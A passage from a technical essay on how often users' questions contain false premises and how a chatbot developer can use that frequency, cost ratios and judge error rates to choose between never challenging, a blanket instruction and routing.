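Outside researchers can't sample private traffic, so they often use WildChat, the source of the 13% estimate. Sheahan and Carroll tested how well it represents ChatGPT traffic. They had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in production. The rates differed by a factor of about 3 on average, and by far more for failures that mostly occur when a model uses tools or works on long tasks.

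The factor of 3 comes from comparing how often models misbehave, not how often users are mistaken, so it may not apply to false premises. If it does, the true frequency could be from 4% to 39%, and the ratio at which routing becomes worthwhile could be from 7.4 (at 4%) to 0.5 (at 39%). Sampling one's own traffic removes this source of uncertainty.

Developers have published less about how they choose thresholds. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that errors are worse than abstentions, but give no ratio. They compare two models on a set of factual questions. One answers 22% correctly, gets 26% wrong and abstains on the rest, while the other answers 24% correctly and gets 75% wrong. The second model is preferable only if one right answer does more good than about 25 wrong answers do harm.

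OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses which model will answer and is trained on when users switch models, which replies they prefer, and measured correctness. Given the satisfaction ratings in the previous section, a system tuned on preferences alone would probably challenge false premises too rarely.

### Updating the estimate as traffic changes

A frequency measured once will go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that many failure rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

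With a cost ratio of 3 and the error rates above, routing is the best of the three policies when between 10% and 31% of questions have false premises. The judge from the earlier example would flag 13% of all questions at the bottom of that range and 30% at the top. A developer can keep routing as long as the flag rate stays well inside those limits. If the rate comes close to either limit, annotators should label a new sample, because the judge's error rates may have changed.

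The developer should also repeat the measurement after changing the model or the policy. Users who receive a correction may ask fewer follow-up questions based on the same mistake, so the policy can lower the frequency of false-premise questions. A burst of joke or test questions can raise it for a few days.

### Objections to thresholds based on frequency

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in benchmarks that many companies share, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the user group. They also want every company to accept the scoring. Their stated confidence thresholds can therefore be somewhat arbitrary or even random. A single deployment has one application and a narrower group of users, so its developer can estimate harms that a benchmark designer can't. The estimate can be rough, because any ratio between 2.2 and 9.0 leads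 to routing when 13% of questions have false premises.

Their objection is harder to answer when harms vary from question to question. Users may ask a pharmacy chatbot about opening hours or about mixing two medicines. Separate cost ratios for these subjects would help, but a question's wording doesn't always reveal what the user will do with the answer.

A model can judge each question separately and challenge it whenever the probability of a false premise exceeds the threshold set by how harmful each kind of error is. If these probabilities were exact, the model would not need the overall frequency of false premises. But the developer still has to check them, and the overall frequency provides a simple test, because the average probability across all questions should equal it.

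A model can pass this test and still barely distinguish false-premise questions from sound ones. In Wagner's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B estimated the chance of a false premise at an average of 7% for sound questions and 16% for false-premise questions. If 13% of questions had false premises, its average estimate would be about 8%. Adding 5 percentage points to every estimate would correct the average but wouldn't widen the gap between the two kinds of question. Until models can distinguish them better, the decision to abstain has to depend heavily on how common false-premise questions are.

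**An average can hide a group of users who ask false-premise questions much more often.** Suppose nine-tenths of a chatbot's questions come from users whose questions contain a false premise 10% of the time, and the rest come from users whose questions contain one 40% of the time. The overall frequency is 13%. At a cost ratio of 2, a developer relying on that average would never have the chatbot challenge a premise, although routing would reduce harm to the second group by almost a third.

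Routing only the second group's questions causes 235 units of harm per 1,000 questions, compared with 260 for never challenging and 273 for routing everyone. The developer can do this without personal data if the groups differ by subject or by the page from which users open the chatbot. A false premise earlier in the conversation is another possible signal. Small groups, however, supply few questions to label. If 20 of 50 questions from a group have a false premise, the interval for the false-premise rate runs from about 28% to 54%, which is wide but enough to justify routing in this example.

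If nobody knows the frequency, a developer could choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad, an approach that Saerens and colleagues mention. With a cost ratio of 3 and any frequency from 0% to 100% possible, that policy is the blanket instruction, because the other two do worst when every question has a false premise. But at a realistic frequency of 13%, the blanket instruction would cause 597 units of harm per 1,000 questions, compared with 348 for routing.

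A more sensible version considers only plausible frequencies and compares each policy with the best policy at each frequency. At frequencies between 8% and 21%, never challenging causes up to 154 more units of harm than the best policy, the blanket instruction up to 347 more, and routing up to 28 more. A developer can therefore reasonably start with routing and collect labels while it runs.
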